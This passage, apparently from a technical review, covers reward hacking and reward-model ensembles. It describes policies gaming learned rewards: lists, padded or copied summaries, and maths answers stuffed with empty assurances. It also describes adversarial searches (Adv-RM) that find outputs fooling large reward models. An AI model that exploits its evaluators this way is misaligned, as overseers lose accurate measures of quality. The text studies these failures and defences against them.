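With a weight of 0.1, the choice of reward hardly matters. At 0.05, the single reward model's policy has already declined while the pretrain ensemble's policy is still improving. At 0.025, all three policies have declined, though the pretrain ensemble's has declined by far the least. With reward models of 3 billion parameters, neither ensemble's dialogue policy declined even at a weight of 0.01. However, this evaluator was trained on the same preference data, so it probably missed some of the hacking.

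Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post every 2,000 training steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them, using the Spearman rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones). The correlation fell during training, most of all when the KL penalty was weak and the two reward models came from different pretraining runs. A policy trained against one reward model was increasingly producing outputs that the others ranked differently. An ensemble should help in this situation, and the table shows that it did.

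### Five exploits that the ensemble rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the policies were writing. Using reward models of 770 million parameters, they trained one policy against a pretrain ensemble with the mean rule and others against its individual members. They found five changes in the outputs that the ensemble did not prevent:

- Dialogue replies turned into lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, compared with roughly half of the trained policy's replies.
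- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- Reddit summaries also copied more. The longest passage shared with the original post doubled.
- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries contained fewer numbers.

Some of these habits were already weakly present in the preference data. Preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more, and training greatly amplified both tendencies. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so the reward models' preference for them must have arisen less directly, perhaps from features that often accompany lists.

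On news summaries, the ensemble members had learned to reward consistency with the article. A summary that makes fewer claims is less likely to contradict the article, and leaving out numbers removes claims that are easy to get wrong. Every member rewarded these omissions. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that this is why ensembles improved results only slightly on this task and why separate pretraining made little difference.

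The list habit reached about 50% for the ensemble's policy and for three of the policies trained against individual members, but the other two members' policies did not go as far. A majority of members was therefore enough to make the mean reward favour lists. This fits the definition in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), which treats hacking as a property of the combined reward and not of any single component. A combination is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than some other policy that it ranks lower. The minimum rule might have resisted the lists, but the experiment did not test it on them.

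The evidence for calling the lists and longer summaries hacks is that they took the outputs far outside the range of the preference data. The experiment did not ask people whether each change made the outputs worse, and a list or a long summary isn't necessarily bad. A regular expression was enough to detect the lists, and counting characters revealed the growth in length. Both measures can show that training has gone wrong, but not which individual answers are exploits.

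### Why the verdicts differ

The studies found that an ensemble usually beats a single reward model, but they differ on whether it can eliminate reward hacking. Much of that difference probably comes from how each study defined real quality.

In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, the gold reward model both produced the labels and scored the results. If that model favoured padded answers, padding counted as real quality, and exploiting this preference could not show up as a falling gold score. Randomly flipping some labels did not change this, because a flip sometimes favours a long answer and sometimes a short one, which adds noise without teaching all the members the same preference. Human raters who mistake length for thoroughness, by contrast, push every member towards longer answers. Ensembles are good at averaging out random errors, which were the main kind in the synthetic labels.

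Eisenstein and colleagues explain the difference in verdicts similarly, citing their human preference data and their study of real hacks. They also cite their tests of pretrain ensembles, but these can't explain their more negative verdict. Coste and colleagues used only finetune ensembles, which are less varied, yet reached the more favourable verdict. If the type of ensemble were the main cause, Coste and colleagues should have been the more negative.

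The studies also ran PPO differently. Coste and colleagues plotted gold scores during a run, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained a new policy roughly to convergence at each KL weight. A policy partway through training may not yet exploit the reward model as much as its KL divergence allows.

The two studies' apparent disagreement about combination rules may come partly from the size of their reward models. The cautious rules clearly helped the proxies with 44 million parameters and noisy labels. In the human-preference study, the mean was usually at or near the top, but the cautious rules did slightly better on Reddit summaries when the reward models were small. Both results make sense if small reward models make more erratic errors, which a cautious rule can catch. Neither study varied only the source of the labels, so it remains uncertain how much of the difference is due to model size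 and how much to the labels.

### Evaluators from different model families

The ensemble members in the human-preference study were all versions of T5, so a more varied ensemble might have caught what they missed. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested an ensemble from four model families. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, to solve school mathematics problems. Instead of training reward models on preferences, they asked existing language models "Is the answer correct?" and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. The problems have known answers, so accuracy measured real quality exactly.

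When the policy acted as its own evaluator, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. Rentschler and Roberts then kept training far beyond that point, and accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. The policy had started padding its solutions with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeating its final answer over and over.

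A repeat of the experiment used the average reward from four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had learned templates that most of the evaluators rewarded.

Under the averaging rule, one very low probability would have reduced the reward sharply, because the rule averaged the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.75, but the reward is the same as if all four had given 0.31. The collapse therefore suggests that no evaluator gave low enough probabilities, or gave them often enough, to stop it. The experiment did not test the minimum rule. One of the four evaluators also changed along with the policy, so a fully independent group might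 have lasted longer.

Providing a few known answers helped more than adding evaluators. When the self-evaluating policy was shown the correct answer before judging its own solution on 1% of the prompts, its accuracy declined slightly late in training instead of collapsing. With 10%, accuracy stayed stable. This remedy requires some prompts from the same task with checkable answers, which are hard to find in creative writing or counselling.

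### Discarding responses when judges disagree

Training can also use disagreement to select which responses the policy learns from. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) applied this idea in *Judging the Judges* to rubric-based training, where a large language model judge replaces the reward model and rates each response against a written list of what a good answer should contain. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical and science questions, using either one judge or two.

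Their training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples eight responses to each prompt and compares every reward with the group's average. Responses above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. For each response, the filter computes

d = (highest rating − lowest rating)/(L − 1),

where L is the top of the rating scale, which starts at 1. If d exceeds a threshold τ, the filter replaces the response's reward with the average of the remaining responses, so the response has no effect on the update. On a five-point scale with τ = 0.3, this happens when the ratings differ by more than 1.2 points.

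A second mechanism gives more weight to more confident judges. Each judge assigns a probability to every rating from 1 to 5, which gives an average rating E and a variance V. The combined reward is the average of the judges' E values, weighted by 1/(1 + V). Suppose one judge puts all its probability on 3 and the other splits its probability equally between 3 and 5. Their average ratings are 3 and 4, and their weights are 1 and 0.5. The weighted average is 3.33, where a plain average would be 3.5.

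Before training, the policy scored 25.7% on the English part of HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Training against a single judge raised the score to between 29.6% and 33.9%, depending on the judge. Training against a plain average of ratings from Google's Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 30.7%, worse than using DeepSeek alone. The table shows the results with the filter. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was the main evaluator but had also served as a training judge, so Liu and colleagues had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, grade the same responses.

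| Judges used in training | GPT-4o-mini's score (%) | GLM-5.3-Flash's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 29.6 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek alone | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average with filter | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weighting with filter | 36.4 | 35.5 |

The last row is the strongest evidence for the method, since that policy ranked first with both evaluators. The judges' fees for the run were $4.46, compared with $18.42 for a run with GPT-4o as the single judge, which produced a worse policy. The Gemini and DeepSeek pair is less convincing because it beat DeepSeek alone only when GPT-4o-mini did the grading.

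Liu and colleagues call the filter their most effective mechanism, but its results were less consistent in their other tests. When DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini gave whole-number ratings without confidence weights, the filtered ensemble scored 29.5%, well below either judge alone. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward and DeepSeek helped only with the filtering, the score was 34.2%, barely above the 33.9% for GPT-4o-mini alone.

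The results also varied erratically with the filter's threshold. On a sample of 1,000 prompts, the unfiltered Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 31.4%. Removing about 2% of the responses lowered the score to 27.3%, removing 5% raised it to 33.0%, and removing 9% lowered it to 30.1%. A filter that works by removing unreliable rewards should not do so much harm at 2% and then help at 5%, so chance differences between training runs are a more likely cause. The confidence intervals for HealthBench come from resampling the test prompts, so they don't cover such differences. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Liu and colleagues averaged five training runs, and the best ensemble's lead over the best single judge (41.2% against 40.6%) was not statistically significant.

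In one of their examples, the filter removed a response about whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to respect the refusal, but the response justified overriding it. GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99 out of 5 and a newer DeepSeek model gave it 1.96. The disagreement correctly flagged a bad response that one judge had rated highly. But the filter only cancels the effect of such a response, while trusting the stricter judge would have made the policy less likely to repeat it. Liu and colleagues warn that the filter may discard cases in which one judge correctly identifies a safety problem that the other misses.

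In the runs that produced these examples, the filter removed about a quarter of 25,600 responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those. Most of this disagreement therefore reflects a constant difference in strictness. Standardising each judge's ratings first would remove much of that difference, so the filter would act on more specific disagreements, though the paper does not report a test of this.

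Some problems, such as overly long responses, affected all the judges. Before training, 4% of the policy's responses reached a limit of 4,000 characters. After training, the share ranged from 16% with Gemini as the judge to 97% with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. If two judges both score long answers highly, a filter based on their disagreement won't catch those answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a simple length penalty reduced the share to 0.2% and slightly raised the benchmark score.

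Medical emergencies were another common weakness. On the 132 prompts that described a real emergency, the policies from all five single judges and both filtered ensembles scored below the untrained model. The best ensemble's policy scored 3.4 percentage points lower. The sample is small, and the judges may not have caused the decline.

### What laboratories have disclosed

There is little public evidence that laboratories train their main models against reward-model ensembles. Liu and colleagues observe that even in research on rubric-based training, the judge is usually a single model that receives little attention.

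The closest example from a large laboratory is Gemma 3, a family of open models that Google released in 2025. According to *(논문 요약) Gemma 3 Technical Report (Paper)*, a Korean-language summary of the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the reinforcement learning stage used weight-averaged reward models. The summary lists human feedback, code execution results and known answers to mathematics problems as the sources of reward. It does not give the number of reward models averaged or compare the result with a single model.

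Several sources of reward do not necessarily form an ensemble. A unit test for code and a reward model for conversation usually score different responses, so neither can be used to find errors in the other. Weight averaging combines reward models that learned the same task into one model, so Google had no disagreement to monitor during training unless it also scored the responses with the original reward models.

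## What disagreement between reward models can and cannot reveal

An ensemble of reward models can produce a better policy without identifying any exploits. It can detect exploits only if its members' scores differ more on exploits than on genuine answers, which depends on how much of their error the members share.

### Shared and individual error

Suppose member j of an ensemble gives a response the score

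rⱼ = q + c + uⱼ,

where q is the real quality, c is the error that all J members share, and uⱼ is member j's own error. The errors are independent of one another and average zero over the responses the policy might give. Averaging the scores shrinks only the individual errors, as in the earlier comparison of combining rules:

error variance of the mean = var(c) + var(u)/J.

Disagreement, measured here as variance, does not contain c, because subtracting the mean score from each member's score cancels it:

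expected disagreement = var(u) · (J − 1)/J.

The table applies both formulas to two ensembles of five reward models: a similar ensemble, whose members mostly make the same mistakes, and a varied one, whose members mostly make different mistakes.

| | Similar ensemble | Varied ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| var(c) | 1 | 0.05 |
| var(u) | 0.25 | 2 |
| Error variance of one member | 1.25 | 2.05 |
| Error variance of the mean | 1.05 | 0.45 |
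| Expected disagreement | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The similar ensemble's mean has more than twice the error variance of the varied ensemble's, yet the disagreement among its members is only an eighth as large. An operator who took low disagreement as a sign of reliability would pick the worse ensemble. Adding members would not help the similar ensemble much. With 100 members, its error variance would stay at 1.00, while the varied ensemble's would fall to 0.07.

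A detector has to compare responses scored by the same ensemble. In the simple model, if the individual errors are normally distributed with the same variance for every response, their spread is statistically independent of their average. Disagreement then gives no information about whether the mean score is too high, and its AUC is 0.5.

In practice, disagreement can sometimes reveal errors. One member may occasionally overrate a response by a wide margin, which raises both the mean and the spread of the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues show an example in which one reward model wrongly scored an off-topic reply as positive. Shared and individual errors may also grow together on unusual responses. Disagreement would then be a useful warning of shared error, even though it does not measure it. How often this happens is an empirical question.

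### Why the scores cannot identify shared error

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* extends the derivation to members with unequal error variances and any pattern of correlation. It writes the J scores of a response y to a prompt x as a vector:

r(x, y) = q(x, y)·1 + b(x) + e(x, y).

Here 1 is a vector of ones, b(x) holds the constant that each member adds to every response to the prompt, and e(x, y) holds the errors that vary between responses. With Σ as the covariance matrix of e, and P as the operation that subtracts the members' average from each entry, the two quantities become

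error variance of the mean = (1/J²)·1ᵀΣ1

expected disagreement = (1/J)·‖Pb‖² + (1/J)·tr(PΣ).

The last term equals the average error variance of the members minus the error variance of their mean. In the table, the term is 1.25 − 1.05 = 0.2 for the similar ensemble and 2.05 − 0.45 = 1.6 for the varied one. If the members' individual accuracy stays fixed, any increase in this term lowers the error variance of the mean by the same amount. Among ensembles of equally accurate members, those with higher disagreement therefore have a lower error variance of the mean.

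The term with b comes from the prompt-specific constants that the preference loss does not determine. If one of five members adds 2 to all its scores for a prompt, the expected disagreement for that prompt rises by 0.64, but the ranking of the responses by mean score stays the same.

The paper then proves that no analysis of the scores alone can recover the shared error. If h(x, y) is any function that averages to zero over the responses to a prompt, adding h to the real quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. For example, every member might score an answer one point higher when it is laid out as a list. People may value lists that much, or all the members may have the same unjustified preference. The scores are identical in both cases, so nothing an operator computes from them can distinguish the two.

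The proof implies that adding more members of the same kind, improving the weights or using a more elaborate measure of spread cannot solve the problem by themselves. An operator also needs either a separate source of information about quality or an assumption about how the shared errors behave. The paper mentions CARE, a 2026 method that makes such an assumption by modelling quality and shared confounders as hidden variables, so its results depend on that model being right.

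### How much a limited search can exploit

Shared error does harm when a policy or a sampling procedure looks for it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* analyses a search that draws K responses and keeps the one with the highest mean score. It assumes that the error of the mean is centred on zero for each prompt, apart from the constant offset, and has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. Statisticians call such errors sub-Gaussian. The guarantees are:

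- expected overstatement of the selected response ≤ b̄(x) + √(2v·log K)
- expected loss of quality compared with the best of the K responses ≤ 2·√(2v·log K)

Here b̄(x) is the members' average offset for the prompt. The first guarantee holds because the expected value of the largest of K such errors is at most the square root. For the second guarantee, suppose the search does not select the best response. The selected response then has a higher score, so its error exceeds the best response's error by at least the difference in quality. The loss in quality therefore cannot exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors among the K responses.

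With normally distributed errors and K = 32, the bound on overstatement, excluding the offset, is 2.70 for the similar ensemble and 1.77 for the varied one. Raising K to 1,024 multiplies both bounds by only √2.

This slow growth depends on the tails of the error distribution. Under the assumption, best-of-n sampling can lower expected real quality by at most √(2v·log n) below its starting value. For large n, this bound is nearly proportional to d, the square root of the KL divergence. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, d(a − b·d), eventually falls faster than the bound allows. Either the actual decline flattens beyond the range they tested, or real reward models make larger errors than the assumption allows.

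The guarantees also cover a search that uses earlier scores to choose what to try next, provided that the errors remain centred and sub-Gaussian given the search history. Policy training can break this condition by moving towards responses that the reward models overrate, and the paper states that its result does not certify unrestricted training. The second guarantee is also limited because it compares the selected response only with the other K − 1 responses. If the policy has learned to put the same exploit in every response, the shared error becomes part of the constant offset, and the guaranteed loss can be small even though all K responses are bad.

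### Measuring shared error against an outside anchor

If an anchor's estimate of quality contains independent noise with variance τ², comparing the members' scores with the anchor adds the same apparent error to every member's score. This raises the estimated error variance of the ensemble mean by τ² but does not change the disagreement between members. In a simulation where the true error variance was 0.625, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* obtained an estimate of 1.626 from an anchor with τ² = 1.

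Using two anchors fixes this. Measuring the errors against each anchor separately and taking the covariance between the two sets of results cancels the noise, as long as the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. In the same simulation, this gave 0.623. An exact check of the answer and a learned reward model are more likely to meet the independence condition than two related language models, which are unlikely to meet it.

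The paper also measured the errors of real reward models. Its largest ensemble in this test had two DeBERTa models, one Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and one Mistral model with 7 billion. Their errors were so strongly correlated that the four were worth about 1.5 independent models. The formula for this effective number is

J_eff = J/(1 + (J − 1)·ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two members' errors. A value of 1.5 for four models implies a ρ of a little over 0.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited supply of similar models would be worth only about two independent ones. The paper cites a 2026 study by Kohli that reached a similar figure, about two effective votes from nine leading models in seven families.

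The estimate of 1.5 is uncertain because the anchor was a single Llama reward model. Independent noise in the anchor would make the ensemble's errors look more alike than they are, while any errors the anchor shared with the ensemble would go undetected. In the same test, with 32 responses per prompt from each of two small language models, moving from one reward model to four cut the overstatement by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other, but cut the loss of quality by only 10% and 16%. The paper treats these figures as descriptive because its records did not allow a paired comparison.

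A later test used school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, where an exact check shows whether an answer is correct. Five reward models chose among 32 answers per problem from a very small language model. At least one answer was correct on 44 of the 120 test problems. The mean rule selected a correct answer on 12 of them. The minimum, a penalty on disagreement and weights based on the error covariance each did so on 13, so none had a reliable advantage over the mean. The best single reward model, chosen in advance on other problems, selected a correct answer on 9. The full ensemble's gain over a single model, averaged over the choice of that model, was 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

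The paper also tried to certify the ensemble on the same problems by estimating v from two anchors and adding a margin for sampling error. The median estimate was 0.017, but with 80 pairs of answers the margin was about 0.61. In all 855 combinations of ensemble, rule and search size, the guarantee was no better than the largest loss the scale allowed. A useful margin would have required about 100,000 pairs.

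Anchors are hardest to find for the tasks that most need a preference reward model. On GSM8K, the scores of two learned anchors from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts, the correlation was −0.21, so the anchors tended slightly toward opposite rankings. Neither can be treated as ground truth on those prompts without other evidence about which is right.

### Disagreement on ordinary responses

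Researchers first became interested in reward-model ensembles partly because human labels are expensive. If disagreement shows what the reward model has not yet learned, people should label the pairs with the most disagreement. Christiano and colleagues (2017) had some success with this on simulated robots and Atari games, reducing the data needed in about three quarters of the tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried it on summaries of Reddit posts.

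The main reward models had 417 million parameters. Each ensemble member had a new random final layer and trained on its own random half of the pairs. At each step, the procedure drew 16 unlabelled pairs and obtained the human label for the one estimated to be most informative. One version picked the pair on which the members' predicted preferences varied most. Across five repeats of the experiment, neither this version nor two alternatives did significantly better after 4,096 labels than choosing pairs at random.

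Gleave and Irving then tested whether the uncertainty estimates were at fault. A pair can be hard to predict because people are divided about it, which more data will not change, or because the reward model had too little training data. Ensemble disagreement is supposed to measure only the second problem. To separate the two, they trained one reward model on all the human labels and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained an ensemble on a subset of the pairs, with labels drawn from those probabilities, and compared how much its members disagreed on each pair with how far the ensemble's prediction was from the first model's.

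The rank correlation was at most 0.36. It rose modestly with more members and larger models, but giving the members different data made no significant difference. Yet the ensemble's combined predictions were well calibrated, meaning that when it gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70% of the time. An ensemble can therefore estimate its average error rate accurately and still be poor at identifying which of its predictions are wrong. The test may have overstated how well the ensemble identifies its errors, because a reward model stood in for the truth and any bias the ensemble shared with that model did not count as an error.

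*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports a small, more recent test of the same idea, which trained one policy on prompts with high disagreement and another on random prompts for each of three random seeds. The first policy scored higher on a separate reward model each time, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The 95% interval for the average difference runs from −0.023 to 0.069, which is too wide to show whether training on high-disagreement prompts helps.

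### From −0.05 to −0.70

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, measured how disagreement between two reward models correlates with response quality. They trained the models, each with 8 billion parameters, on the same preferences with different random seeds, and used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the data and measure quality. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05 on ordinary responses from the starting policy and −0.70 on those from a policy trained to produce text that one reward model overrates and the other does not. The first reward model gave similar scores to both sets, so its score alone would not have separated them.

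Disagreement accounts for about 0.3% of the variance in quality among ordinary responses and about half among the adversarial ones, based on the squared correlations. This pattern suits a detector that ignores small differences in spread and responds only to extreme values.

Bukharin and colleagues conclude that penalising disagreement throughout policy training is not ideal. Early in training, most responses resemble those of the starting policy. The penalty then lowers the reward of some good responses and leaves the reward of some bad ones unchanged, almost at random, which adds noise to the reward. The penalty becomes informative later, if the policy starts producing responses on which the reward models disagree strongly. One alternative is to apply no penalty until disagreement exceeds the normal range for the starting policy, but they do not test this.

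The −0.05 is weaker evidence against a constant penalty than it appears, because two scores give a very noisy measure of spread. If errors are normally distributed, the standard deviation of the sample variance is 141% of its mean with two reward models and 71% with five, so a larger ensemble might show a clearer relationship on ordinary responses. Coste and colleagues also got good results with a constant variance penalty, although their five reward models were far smaller and probably made more erratic errors.

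The −0.70 correlation also calls for caution, because the search looked for responses on which the two reward models differ and so could not collect exploits that both overrate. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such cases. The correlation therefore describes how well disagreement works on exploits that cause disagreement, and is weak evidence about the exploits a policy would find when trained against both reward models.

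The paper's uncertainty measure is also ambiguous. It is first defined as the standard deviation of the scores, which for two models is proportional to |r₁ − r₂|. The paper later uses the same symbol for r₁ − λ·r₂, with λ set to 8 or more. That quantity is mostly the second model's score with its sign reversed, so it should have a clear negative correlation with quality even on ordinary responses, unless the second model is very poor. The near-zero correlation fits the standard deviation better, but the paper does not state which definition it used.

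### Confidence far from the training data

Eisenstein and colleagues found that their ensembles rewarded five exploits that took outputs far outside the range of the preference data, even though disagreement should work best on unusual responses. They explain this with an earlier finding that ensembles in general tend to estimate their uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where the evidence for the two options is balanced, but underestimate it far from the training data. Policy training moves responses away from the boundary and into regions where all the ensemble members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

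Suppose, for example, that five reward models have learned to add points for length from training responses at most one unit long. They add 0.95, 0.98, 1.00, 1.02 and 1.05 points per unit, and these values are close because all five models learned from the same comparisons. A response ten units long then gets an average score of 10 with a standard deviation of only 0.34, so subtracting one standard deviation lowers the score only to 9.66. The standard deviation would not reach the flagging threshold of 1.3 from the earlier example until the response was about 38 units long. If readers lose patience after two units, the ensemble is badly wrong well before its disagreement reaches that threshold.

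The training data may also contain no pairs in which the preferred and rejected responses differ in a certain feature. The preference loss then doesn't change a linear reward head's weight for that feature, so each ensemble member keeps its starting weight. Disagreement about the feature depends on how the developer chose those starting weights, and it can be small even though no member has learned anything about the feature.

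Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that other uncertainty methods have the same fault if their uncertainty does not reliably grow with distance from the training data (if they are not "distance-aware"). Their example is Monte Carlo dropout, which scores a response several times while randomly switching off parts of one network and uses the spread of the scores as its uncertainty. They recommend methods that explicitly represent how far the responses have shifted from the preference data.

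### Laplace approximation and mean-variance heads

A single reward model can produce an uncertainty estimate that takes distance into account. The Laplace approximation usually applies to the final linear layer, which computes the score θ·z from the network's features z for a response. Training finds the best weights θ. The method then approximates the remaining uncertainty about θ by a normal distribution, whose covariance is the inverse of the matrix

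H = Σ w·(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over the training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, w is larger for close calls, and λ sets how strongly training holds the weights near zero. The standard deviation of a response's score is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

Features that varied a lot between the training responses make H large and the uncertainty small. Suppose that 10,000 pairs differ by about one unit in length and never differ in some other feature, and set w = 1 and λ = 0.01. A response with one unit of the untested feature has an uncertainty of 10, while a response ten units long has an uncertainty of 0.1. The high uncertainty for the untested feature is appropriate, but the uncertainty for extreme length stays low because the data determine the slope precisely. The method measures uncertainty about the weights and assumes that reward is linear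 in each feature. An exploit based on a familiar feature, such as length or list format, can therefore pass with low uncertainty.

A mean-variance head instead treats the reward itself as random, giving each response a mean reward r and a variance s². The chance that one response beats another is then the average of σ(r − r′ + ε), where ε is normal noise with variance s² + s′². If r exceeds r′ by 2, that chance is 88% without noise and about 77% with noise of variance 4. The head learns a large variance where people's choices are inconsistent.

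The Laplace uncertainty estimate shrinks with more data, whereas the variance predicted by a mean-variance head should stay large on questions that divide people. Neither measures a bias that the labels share. If raters consistently prefer long answers, their choices contain little noise about length, so the predicted variance can be small for a padded answer. The predicted variance is also itself an extrapolation far from the training data.

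*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, describes mean-variance heads but leaves them out of its experiments. It tested four methods:

- a Laplace approximation on a linear head
- an ensemble of 20 small neural-network heads on one frozen network
- an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters
- Monte Carlo dropout with 20 random masks

Each training run used one of three preference datasets, which had about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs. The methods were tested on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of preference pairs. The starting networks were either general Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or versions with up to 8 billion that had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million pairs. The adapters and dropout were tried only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require.

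Each method gives a response the interval r ± β·u. *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap, and ranks the methods by

score = CT/(T + 0.2·F) − CF/(F + 0.2·T),

where T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF are the confident ones among them. Suppose a method gets 800 of 1,000 pairs right and is confident about 400 of those and 40 of the 200 it gets wrong. Its score is 400/840 − 40/360, or about 0.37.

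The Laplace head ranked highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small heads when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. The starting network mattered more than the choice of method, especially for the two methods that keep the network frozen. Both did much better on networks already trained as reward models, and on the general Qwen 3 models they did worse than adapters and dropout. This makes sense for the Laplace head, since distance in z is informative only if z represents the features that affect quality.

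The four methods differed little in calibration. In the detailed comparison on models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, each method's predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average. The error of the interval bounds was below 0.01, but such a low error is easy to achieve. The measure counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside a bound, so an interval from 0 to 1 would have no error.

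The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Accuracy generally improved or levelled off with size, but confident mistakes fell more slowly than confident correct predictions rose. The small-head ensemble's bounds also became much less reliable on the general 32-billion-parameter model. All these results come from fixed benchmark pairs. *RewardUQ* left out policy training to study the uncertainty estimates in isolation, so its rankings do not establish which method would best flag outputs from a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model.

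## Searching for outputs that fool a reward model, and retraining on them

An ensemble scores the responses the policy produces, so a developer learns of an exploit only after the policy has found it. The developer can also search for exploits, add them to the preference data as examples of bad responses, and retrain the reward model before training the real policy. Researchers call this adversarial training.

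### The proposal of 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda on accidents in machine learning, described an agent and its reward function as adversaries. The agent can try anything that raises its reward, but a fixed reward function cannot respond. The paper suggested making the reward function an agent too, which would search for situations that the trained system rates as high reward but a human labels as low reward. This checking agent would have to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks. The paper also suggested averaging several rewards or taking their minimum, but warned that some bad behaviour might affect all of them in a correlated way.

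*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argued that agents would likely have some trouble exploiting a learned reward model, because they would first have to bring about the observations it misjudges in their environment. A language model doesn't face this obstacle, since its output is the reward model's input. The paper also argued that improving the reward model could in principle solve reward gaming, but described whether this would work in practice as one of the biggest open questions about the approach.

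The 2016 proposal needs a human to label what the search finds, and Bukharin and colleagues consider this labeling too expensive and difficult. They cite a 2024 method that trained a verifier against an adversary without human labels, but it only works on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses an opponent model to train a model that checks individual reasoning steps.

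### How Adv-RM searches

Adv-RM, the method that Bukharin and colleagues developed at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech, uses another reward model in place of the human. The reward model under attack is the target, with score R₁, and the other is the comparison model, with score R₂. Both scores are standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An adversarial policy starts as a copy of the ordinary starting policy and trains by reinforcement learning on this reward:

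- R₁ − λ·R₂, if R₁ > T
- R₁ − C, otherwise

T is the average score that the target gives to the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. C is a large penalty for responses that don't beat this average. The paper prints C as −25, which would turn the penalty into a bonus, so the sign is presumably a mistake. The weight λ was 8, 10 or 12.

The table gives R₁ − λ·R₂ for four invented responses, before the threshold applies, and shows why the weight and the threshold are necessary.

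| Target's score | Comparison model's score | Value with λ = 10 | Value with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −2.0 | 21 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | −8 | 0.1 |
| 6.0 | 3.0 | −24 | 3 |
| −1.0 | −3.0 | 29 | 2 |

The search is meant to find responses like the one in the top row, which the target overrates and the comparison model does not. With equal weights, the response scoring 6.0 and 3.0 would have the same value, although both reward models rate it highly and differ only in how highly. A weight of 10 makes its value very low. The response in the bottom row has the highest value but fools neither reward model, and the threshold excludes it if T is 0.

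A filter selects from the responses that the adversarial policy produces throughout its training. A response must score above T with the target, and its weighted difference R₁ − λ·R₂ must have a z-score above 1.96, measured against responses from the starting policy. If the two models' scores on those starting-policy responses have a correlation of 0.8 and λ = 10, the weighted difference has a standard deviation of √(1 + 100 − 16), or 9.2, so the cut-off is about 18.1. A response with a target score of 1.0 then passes if the comparison model scores it below about −1.7. In practice, the filter mostly checks that the comparison model's score is in the bottom few per cent.

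Bukharin and colleagues removed each part of their method in turn to see how much it contributed, using the same synthetic setting as their correlation test and a gold reward model as the judge. An attack succeeded if the response scored above the starting policy's average on the target model but more than 1.96 standard deviations below average on the gold model. The full method succeeded on 92.9% of prompts. The rate was 73.3% without the filter, 16.4% with equal weights, and zero without the threshold.

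### Attacks on three large reward models

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three reward models that did well on RewardBench, using an adversarial policy with only 8 billion parameters. One target was the 70-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron model, which also served as the comparison model for the other two. When Llama-Nemotron was the target, the comparison model was an in-house NVIDIA model. Each test paired an adversarial response with another response, and the attack succeeded if the target and the judge preferred different responses. Four people judged about 50 pairs per target without knowing which method had produced them. Two language models judged responses to a separate set of 128 prompts.

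| Target reward model | Human judges (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) | Llama 405B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma, 27 billion parameters | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79 | 76 | 82 |

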